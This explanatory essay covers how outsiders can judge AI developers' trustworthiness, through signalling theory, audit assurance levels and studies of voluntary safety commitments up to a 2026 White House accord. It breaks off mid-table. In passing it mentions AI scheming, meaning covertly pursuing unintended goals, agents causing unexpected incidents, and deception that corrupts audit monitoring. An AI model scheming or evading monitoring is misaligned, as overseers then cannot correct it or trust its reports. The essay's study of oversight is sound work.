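# How AI developers earn trust: outside evaluation, published failures and accepted limits on deployment

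## What it means to trust an AI developer by degrees

An AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models, usually for other people to use. The best-known developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, say that they value safety. Outsiders can't easily see whether they act on it, but many others have to form a view. These include a hospital that wants to run a model on patients' letters, the insurer that would cover the hospital, a government deciding whether to regulate, and a rival developer wondering whether it can risk slowing down.

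Outsiders know much less than the developer does. The company has the training records and internal test results, and its staff know who objected to a release and what happened next. It may also use models in-house that it never sells. Outsiders have only the product and whatever the company chooses to publish, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this usually settles little. Someone reading a published test result often cannot tell how the company ran the test, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether someone played down the bad parts. Full disclosure would not fully solve the problem, because some details would help people break the safeguards and others take an expert to interpret.

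If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one that uses the same words, the likely consequence is what economists call adverse selection. Careful work costs money, and the careful developer gets nothing back for it. Brundage and colleagues see this danger in the market for frontier AI, the field's name for the most capable general-purpose systems. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which calls for independent certification, goes further, arguing that the market already fails to distinguish responsible AI from its imitation after a decade of corporate activity under that label. Rival developers have a similar problem, because a company that cannot check whether its competitors are cutting corners has a reason to cut corners too.

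### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, an attitude towards someone, from trustworthiness, a property that person has or lacks. It adds that trust can be justified, meaning it rests on good evidence, and still be misplaced.

Public debate tends to confuse being trusted with deserving trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture given during the financial crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that people talk far more about who is trusted than about who deserves to be. She cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures are easy to collect but do not help anyone choose a doctor. People can also badly misplace their trust or distrust. Investors entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, and some parents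 refused the MMR vaccine, exposing their children to the greater risk of measles.

Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, and O'Neill gives a reason that applies to companies: "the untrustworthy have to try to mask their untrustworthiness". A careless AI developer will therefore publish safety pages that read much like a careful developer's. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) look for mechanisms that let developers earn trust "if they are trustworthy". That condition matters because a practice that raised public confidence in every developer equally would be good publicity but wouldn't show which developers deserved that confidence.

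*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report with the same lead author as the auditing paper, borrows a widely cited definition from the management literature that divides trustworthiness into benevolence, ability and integrity. A trustworthy developer wants a good outcome, has the skill and resources to bring it about, and follows through when doing so becomes expensive. Published principles mostly concern benevolence, which is also the quality outsiders have the least evidence about. Avin and colleagues leave motives mostly outside the scope of their mechanisms, which seems right, because outsiders can hope to check competence and conduct.

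### From a declaration to a practice

A developer that says "we take safety seriously" is making a declaration of values, a statement of principles or intentions that takes little effort to make and that outsiders cannot check. Companies have made many such declarations; Avin and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found more than 80 organisations with "AI ethics principles". The statement may well be sincere, but no event would show it to be false. A company could test a model for one afternoon, release it, and still say that it takes safety seriously.

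A verifiable claim is precise enough that an outsider with suitable access could show it to be false. One example is "we test every model for dangerous biological capability before release", where the capability is helping someone make a biological weapon. A single model released without the test would disprove it. The sample claims in a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues also differ in how verifiable they are. An inspector could check a company's promise to follow its own written data-use rules against its records, but would have no starting point for checking a promise to act in line with society's interests.

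Precision helps the outsider only up to a point, though. The words "with suitable access" matter in that definition because anyone can see the release date, but only the company can see the test logs. The claim also doesn't specify how hard the testers tried, what result would have counted as dangerous, or whether a dangerous result would have stopped the release. It could be true even if the developer ran only a weak test on every model.

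Now suppose that an outside body runs the biological test itself and publishes what it finds. The developer is now doing more than making a claim, because it no longer picks the questions or writes up the answers, and a bad result would come out. But the public now has to judge the outside body, including how much access it had and who funds it, and publishing a result does not by itself hold back a release. More generally, Avin and colleagues write that auditing adds to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has consequences.

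The 2020 report uses air travel as a comparison. Passengers rely on the laws, inspections and engineering norms around a plane's manufacturer, rather than on a campaign about how much the manufacturer cares. The report concedes in a footnote that recent crashes show even these safeguards need constant watching.

### Reliance that grows in steps

Graduated trust is reliance on a developer that people extend in steps as checked evidence accumulates, and withdraw when the evidence turns against the developer. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The closest idea in the literature is probably the "well-calibrated" trust of the 2020 report, where confidence in a claim or actor is proportional to the available evidence. According to the report, people without checkable claims may fall into blind trust or blind rejection, and so use AI too much or too little.

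Trust in an AI developer is specific to a purpose. Philosophers often treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A hospital might sensibly let a model summarise letters long before it lets the same model suggest doses. Evidence about one purpose is also a poor guide to another. A test that finds no dangerous biological capability in a model doesn't show whether the company can prevent theft of its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

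The auditing paper of 2026 proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which could serve as a scale for degrees of trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the top level they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper puts the best current practice at level one and says that levels three and four are not yet feasible. If that is right, nobody in January 2026 had grounds for more than the lower levels of trust in any frontier developer, however well it behaved.

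People must be able to withdraw their trust because what they are trusting keeps changing. Developers update models, add tools and alter the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

Calling any of this trust is open to a philosophical objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that past some point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less they trust them. On Annette Baier's influential view, trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance, such as on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. By that standard, graduated trust looks like monitored reliance. It fits better with risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone means judging the risk of relying on them to be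 low enough. But the objection may matter less than it seems, because no evaluator sees every training run or sits in on every decision. The developer always keeps some discretion, which leaves people open to the kind of betrayal Baier describes.

### Three practices

The first way a developer can offer more than words is to accept outside evaluation, in which someone else sets the methods and draws the conclusions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, some look for bad behaviour, and some examine the company's safety procedures. An outsider may verify a claim the company has made or measure something it has made no claim about. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems, documents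 and staff. Developers mostly grant access voluntarily. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

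A developer that publishes its failures volunteers bad news about itself, and Avin and colleagues explain why a company acting alone has little reason to do so. The report damages its reputation, and if competitors keep quiet about their own failures, the company looks worse than they do even when it isn't. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem and suggest a legal duty to report or, until one exists, anonymous disclosure to a third party that the companies trust. A disclosed failure is useful to the public because people can compare it with the company's earlier claims.

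Developers can also accept deployment limits, which are restrictions on releasing or using a model. The 2020 report adopts a definition of responsible development that includes willingness to delay a release, and even to abandon a project that fails to meet a high safety bar. A limit lets people observe that willingness. How much trust it earns depends largely on who can lift it. A company that promises to withhold a model until its safeguards are ready can usually rewrite the promise later. A limit is external when the developer cannot lift it alone, for example because a regulator has to agree.

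### The documents and the outside bodies

The public learns about these practices mostly through four kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added, though NPR observes that there can be little detail about how the company reached its results. A risk report is the developer's argument about how much risk its models and practices pose. It resembles the assurance case that engineers prepare for a nuclear plant, in which an argument backed by evidence supports a main claim such as "this plant is safe".

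A safety framework is a standing policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer usually sets capability thresholds in advance. When a model crosses one, the developer must apply safeguards, test whether they work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before continuing training or releasing the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and note that new laws increasingly build on them. An incident report is a public account of what a system did wrong, how people found out and what the developer changed.

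Five outside bodies come up repeatedly. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and is setting up a separate team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that makes tools for developers, governments and evaluators to monitor agents and interpret the inner workings of models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release.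 Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

The people who write about outside scrutiny often work in it. Miles Brundage, who led both the 2020 report and the 2026 auditing paper, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. His co-authors on the auditing paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the field firsthand, and they also stand to benefit if it expands.

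The question became pressing in 2026, when agents from several companies caused real-world incidents their developers had not expected. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. NPR had also reported that executives of six companies had signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

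## Theory: when an action is evidence and a statement is not

A company that promises to work with outside evaluators gives the public less evidence about whether to trust it than a company that already works with them. Probability theory can express the size of this difference, and two results from the economics of information help explain it.

### How far an action should move a belief

Suppose developers come in two kinds, careful and careless, and an outsider has no idea which kind a particular company is, so the odds are even. Real companies differ by degree and change over time, but two kinds are enough to show how the evidence works. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. To apply it here, the outsider divides how often careful developers do something by how often careless ones do it. The result is called the likelihood ratio, and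 it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (rate among careful developers ÷ rate among careless developers)

If 99 of 100 careful developers and 95 of 100 careless ones publish a declaration of values, 99 of the 194 declarations, or 51%, come from careful developers. An outsider who already gave each developer a 50% chance of being careful learns almost nothing from a declaration. If 80 of the careful developers and 40 of the careless ones adopt some other practice, 80 of the 120 adopters, or 67%, are careful. These rates are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between them. A rarer practice, adopted by 8 careful developers and 4 careless ones, would also give 67%.

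A missing declaration, as with six of the developers, is stronger evidence than a declaration, which the other 194 made. Five of the six are careless, so an outsider who notices that a developer has made no declaration should lower the estimated chance that it is careful to about 17%. Making a declaration helps a company very little, but omitting one would look terrible, which is probably one reason so many companies make one.

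*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and concludes that statements of ethical commitment cannot work as signals on their own. They are informative only if the companies that make them reliably act on them. Even if the staff who write a set of principles are sincere, the document can be useless for predicting what their employer will do.

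### Why careless developers don't copy the practice

Bayes' rule takes the two rates as given, which leaves open why a careless developer would pass up a practice that makes it look careful. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) addresses the same question in hiring, where employers cannot see an applicant's ability beforehand.

In Spence's example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less able group 1 and the more able group 1/2. The employer believes that applicants with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, are worth 2 and that the rest are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1, and it costs the less able group y* and the more able group y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more able group gets the schooling, so the employer's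 belief is correct.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose public trust is worth 10 to a company, and a practice costs a careful developer 4 and a careless one 12. The careful developer gains 6 by adopting it and the careless one would lose 2, so only careful developers adopt it, and outsiders can rely on it as evidence of care. If trust is instead worth 15 and outsiders still trust every adopter, the careless developer gains 3 and adopts it too. Outsiders can then no longer use the practice to distinguish the two, even though the practice hasn't changed. It separates them only while the value of trust lies between their costs.

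Outsiders may notice that careless developers are copying the practice and trust adopters less, which reduces the gain from adopting it and deters some of the copiers. If half of all developers are careful, and the value of trust to a company rises in proportion to outsiders' confidence in it, the process can settle with a quarter of the careless developers adopting the practice. Of the adopters, 80% are then careful, so adoption is still evidence of care, though no longer conclusive. A signal that worked when AI was a small business may therefore work less well once a reputation for safety is worth billions.

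A practice is evidence of care only if it costs careless developers more than careful ones. Spence calls this the critical assumption. A fee doesn't meet it, since an evaluator can charge both kinds of developer the same. The extra cost has to come from the carelessness itself, for example because the evaluator is likely to find more problems that the company must then repair.

Two more points from Spence's model apply to AI. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the cost to abler applicants but gives the employer no new information, so a more costly signal isn't necessarily better. A signal can also work for one kind of job but not another, because its cost may depend on an ability that matters only in the first. A practice that only companies with good computer security can manage may show very little about their honesty.

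Spence was modelling a market with many applicants who each appear rarely and have no reputation to protect. Frontier developers are few and release models again and again, so a broken promise can hurt them later. That gives promises some value, provided outsiders can tell when a company has broken one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, builds its definition around this kind of penalty. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The brief describes four mechanisms:

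- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test models.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start, as when a company builds a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep coming, for example through continuing verification of an AI system.
- Reducible costs also fall due at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

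These mechanisms don't all pass Spence's test. A testing facility costs a careless company as much to build as a careful one, and tied hands work only if somebody notices the breach and penalizes the company. Installment costs look the most useful for trust that grows in steps, because outsiders can see if a company stops paying them. CSET also warns that companies and governments may count costs differently, so an official may mistake what the company considers an ordinary expense for a great sacrifice.

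Rosenstock prefers to ask how hard a signal is to fake. A gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a weak gazelle can't jump that high. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor, players apologise for cheating and promise to cooperate. Either requiring the apologiser to make a sacrifice or making apologies hard to fake could keep false apologies in check, but only when the same players met often enough.

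### What silence means

A developer can also say nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

In a hypothetical market, five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can publish it for free, and buyers can check it. When buyers see no score, they assume the average of the silent developers. If all five are silent, the average is 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That leaves 30 and 10, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can infer that its score is 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

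*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research, mainly on healthcare, education and finance, and finds that sellers often don't all disclose their quality voluntarily, so third parties are needed to disclose it for them. Inferring low quality from a seller's silence depends on several conditions, and AI developers can fail to meet most of them.

Buyers must know that the developer has a result to hide. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five scores, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five untested developers have no result to publish. If the tested developers with 10 and 30 also stay silent, the seven silent developers average about 41. Both gain by hiding their scores, while the tested developer with 50 still prefers to publish. Silence is still mildly bad news, but buyers who took it as proof of a score of 10 would be badly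 wrong about most of the silent group. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a general model, where complete truth-telling is no longer stable once the audience is unsure what the sender knows.

Publication must also have few drawbacks, which may not be true when the details would help people misuse a model. Not every good seller needs to publish, either. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) presents a model of hiring in which some able workers skip the costly qualification because well-informed employers can judge them directly. By the same logic, a developer whose main customers run their own thorough tests might not bother with a public certificate.

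An outsider, such as an auditor, can remove some of the ambiguity by requesting a record that the company certainly keeps. If the company refuses, the reason cannot be that it had nothing to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose in their 2026 auditing paper that auditors draw an adverse inference from any refusal without adequate justification, as financial audit standards already provide. They also propose that a third party settle disputes over what counts as adequate.

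The developer may also have chosen the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who privately picks a test and then decides whether to reveal the result. One of their examples is a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. The student lists an invitation to revise on the CV but leaves out a rejection, so employers can't tell a rejected student from one who never submitted. In the paper's model, sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass, and a regulator could make prices more informative by raising the standard. But when sellers already have some private knowledge of their quality, those with good news can distinguish themselves by choosing harder tests. Passing an easy test that the developer chose should therefore change opinion very little, and passing a hard one rather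 more.

### When the evidence is enough to rely on

None of this settles how confident a person should be before relying on a developer. That depends on what they could gain and lose. Let B be the benefit of relying on a developer that deserves it, L the loss from relying on one that doesn't, and p the probability that it does. Declining to rely brings neither. Relying is worthwhile on average when

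pB − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L ÷ (B + L).

The bar is 50% if the possible loss equals the benefit, 90% if it is nine times the benefit, and 99% if it is 99 times. Graduated trust has steps because the bar rises with the possible loss. A wrong dose does more harm than a poor summary of a letter, so the hospital in the previous section needs stronger evidence before it lets a model suggest doses.

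A practice that 80% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones adopt has a likelihood ratio of 2, so observing it doubles the odds that a developer is careful. From even odds, three independent practices like this give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, just under the 90% bar. A fourth gives 16 to 1, or 94%. An outsider relying only on declarations of values would need 54 independent declarations to reach the same bar.

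The same arithmetic applies to withdrawing trust. Suppose the odds that a developer is careful are 16 to 1, and it then has a type of failure that is four times as common at careless companies as at careful ones. The odds fall to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the developer is careful. The hospital should stop taking dose suggestions from the model but can keep using it for letters.

This formula counts only the losses that the decision-maker takes into account. If a carelessly built model harms people who never chose to use it, a customer that considers only its own losses will set the bar too low. That is one argument for letting regulators or insurers set the bar.

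It is hard to get four independent signals from one company. The same executives approve the safety team, the outside audit and the public report, and a single motive, such as an approaching sale of shares, could prompt all three. Several evaluators may also test the same version of a model and rely on the same company records, in which case one false record would mislead them all.

Suppose that among developers that already have one practice, 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones adopt the next. The second practice then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and seeing both practices raises an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful to 70%, compared with 80% if the practices were independent. Four practices that overlap in this way raise it to only 77%. If every company that adopts the first practice also adopts the rest, the outsider's confidence stays at 67% no matter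 how many practices there are. A fifth safety publication from a company's own staff may therefore be weaker evidence than one finding from someone who shares none of their records or incentives.

### From verifiable claims to levels of assurance

Writers on AI governance have mostly treated this as a practical problem, listing ways to make a developer's claims checkable. Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors proposed ten such mechanisms, in three groups, in a 2020 report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop.

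The institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or make their behaviour visible. They are third-party auditing, red teaming (experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing reports of incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails that record how a company built and used a system, research on interpreting models, and machine-learning methods that protect private data. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics, so that people outside industry can test its claims.

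*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says it is unclear which claims most need checking and that some important claims can't be verified at all. A company might also make and honour precise claims while ignoring the communities its products affect. Avin and colleagues' shorter 2021 follow-up in *Science* drops the hardware mechanisms and divides the remaining seven by who does the work. Four help developers improve their own practice, and the other three (auditing, bounties and incident sharing) give outsiders a reason to examine developers and tell users what they find. By the reasoning above, those three should usually carry more weight with the public, since the developer has less say in the result.

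Neither publication gives a scale for how far an audit should raise confidence. Brundage and colleagues come closer in their 2026 auditing paper with AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe what auditors see at each level and what they could still miss.

| Level | What the auditors see | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, mostly by sending it questions, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
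| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems over months, with samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, including their inner workings, over several years, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
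| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A typical conclusion at AAL-1 would be that three weeks of testing found no sign that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves rather than on the company's word. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive.

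An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company, and auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen. The paper concedes that an outsider who believed the company would exploit any opening still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for that outsider and borrows from arms-control inspections. The paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. It calls for AAL-4 teams to have no shared dependencies, which addresses the problem of signals that all rest on the same source.

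The levels also show that a likelihood ratio always concerns a particular suspicion. An AAL-1 audit can help separate a sloppy company from a competent one, but a company that set out to deceive its auditors would probably pass about as often as an honest one, so for that suspicion the ratio is close to 1 and the audit is almost no evidence. The paper applies the same idea as the reliance threshold when it recommends lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less damage, and higher ones where the risks are more worrying or the temptation to cut corners is strong.

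The paper estimates very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year. Its guesses were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon.

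An audit can also be accurate about what it covered but give a false picture of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might approve the best-known product without examining a riskier internal model, or test settings that the company later changes. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. And even if a product is well defended, thieves may be able to copy the model weights from a poorly defended server.

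### Five questions to put to any practice

The theory suggests what an outsider should ask when a developer points to something it has done.

- Who chose the test? Sellers who choose for themselves tend to pick tests that are easy to pass. The choice includes which model the evaluator sees, under what settings and for how long, because a hard test of the wrong model can be as flattering as an easy test.
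- Could the result have gone against the developer? If careful and careless companies would both have passed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is worth nothing. It helps if someone states beforehand what a failure would look like.
- Who publishes? A developer that can hold back bad results will leave the public with a selection of good ones. The public needs to know that the evaluation took place even when no report appears, since otherwise silence has an innocent explanation.
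- Can the developer withdraw? A company that can end an arrangement as soon as it becomes uncomfortable has risked little by starting it. If it can leave only in public and after notice, the departure itself becomes evidence.
- What did it cost, and what would it have cost a careless company? The difference between the two matters more than the total.

Current access agreements between developers and evaluators differ widely on these questions, so knowing that a company "works with outside evaluators" doesn't answer any of them. The question about withdrawal also matters for how long trust can last. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay Brundage wrote before the 2024 US election, lists what outsiders would need to be confident of before regarding a developer as harmless to others. One item is that if the developer's intentions changed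 for the worse, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

### Can a rich company buy any signal?

In Spence's model, a practice stops working as a signal once the prize exceeds what the practice would cost a careless developer. Trust in a leading AI company is worth billions, so one objection is that a rich company can afford every signal on the list. The prices above strengthen this objection. A top-level audit at $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company just over the Illinois audit law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share from the largest developers.

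The objection holds for practices that cost only money, because a safety institute, a research grant or an expensive conference costs a careless company no more than a careful one. The usual reply is that giving up control is harder to fake than spending money. A small calculation shows how far this is true.

Suppose trust is worth 100 to a developer and an evaluation costs 4. A careful developer always passes. The evaluator exposes a careless one with probability d, and an exposed company gets none of the 100 and suffers a further penalty P, such as lost customers or a fine. A careless developer that seeks evaluation can expect to gain (1 − d) × 100 − 4 − d × P. If the evaluator catches half of careless developers, they will still seek evaluation unless the penalty is above 92. If it catches nine in ten, a penalty of about 7 is enough to deter them. Deeper access can therefore reduce the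 need for severe penalties by helping evaluators catch more careless developers.

Even if every careless developer takes the test, the result is still informative. If the evaluator catches half of them, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the evaluator catches nine in ten, the ratio is 10, and a single pass raises an outsider's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 91%, above the 90% bar. Unlike spending money, which stops being informative once everyone does it, a test that can expose a careless developer remains informative when everyone takes it, as long as the developer cannot bury the result.

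So the reply holds only where the control is real. A company can invite evaluators in and steer them to its best-behaved model. Brundage mentions this trick when he proposes rewards for whistleblowers, and he cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that safety claims are hard to verify even for cars, a much narrower technology than AI. Rosenstock expects the problem to grow with success, following Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. If customers begin to reward companies for having an evaluator on site, some companies will bring one in and show them very little.

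Giving up control can also harm a careful company. Brundage allows that a decisive signal may require an organisation to restrict itself in ways it finds unacceptable. A careful developer might refuse because it fears leaks to a competitor, or because it wants to be able to respond quickly if a rival releases something dangerous. Outsiders who treat every refusal as an admission of guilt will sometimes reject a careful developer.

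## Document studies: promises and published claims compared with conduct

Without access to a developer, researchers can still compare what it promised with what it later published, so they can cover many companies at once. But the companies write most of the documents, and a study can easily end up measuring how well they write them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and direct AI at problems such as climate change. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and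 the White House set up no way of monitoring them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or the team couldn't find any.

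The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.) The scoring rule is also harshest here, because companies have a good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. A zero could mean poor security or good security that nobody wrote about. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

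The next-lowest result they highlight, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse, because a reward can't attract reports if outsiders don't know about it.

Some high scores are weaker evidence of good conduct than they appear. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so met the indicators automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule.

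A high score also doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores may be some evidence of which companies are careful, but very little evidence of whether signing affects what a company does.

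### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, so anyone could see who missed the deadline.

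The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the 16 companies that had signed the commitment, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. The missing documents are easy to confirm, but the grades are a campaigning organisation's opinion of the documents that did appear. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

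A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework that commits it to little. Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A young industry was likely to score poorly on criteria from established ones, so comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, which suggests that much stronger commitments were already feasible.

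The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for trust than the low scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, outsiders cannot show that it broke the promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can do the same without breaking their commitments.

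Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contain but did not check whether the companies follow them, so a company could earn the top score while ignoring its own framework. Compliance may soon matter more, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation, and a company worried about fines has a reason to keep its promises vague.

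### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The five companies other than xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

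Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause on auditors, which commits each company to an outside assessment of whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

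However, the company decides what its controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak set of controls works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, although they plan to meet regularly to set standards. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

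The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), adds that it is one page long and quotes the president calling the approach "self-policing". The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Zuckerberg argued that multiple layers of audit and review should already give people more confidence in the technology.

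Whether they should depends on what the companies do next, and the Accord sets no test for that. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publicly report their actions about six months after making a commitment, which here would be the end of March 2027. By then an outsider could reasonably look for the following.

| Layer | Conduct that would count as keeping the promise | Conduct that would count against the company |
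|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | It lists the models it monitors, including those it uses only in-house, and the dangers it monitors them for | It releases a model that the monitoring doesn't cover |
| Internal team | It names the person in charge and says who can overrule them | The team reports to the people whose work it checks |
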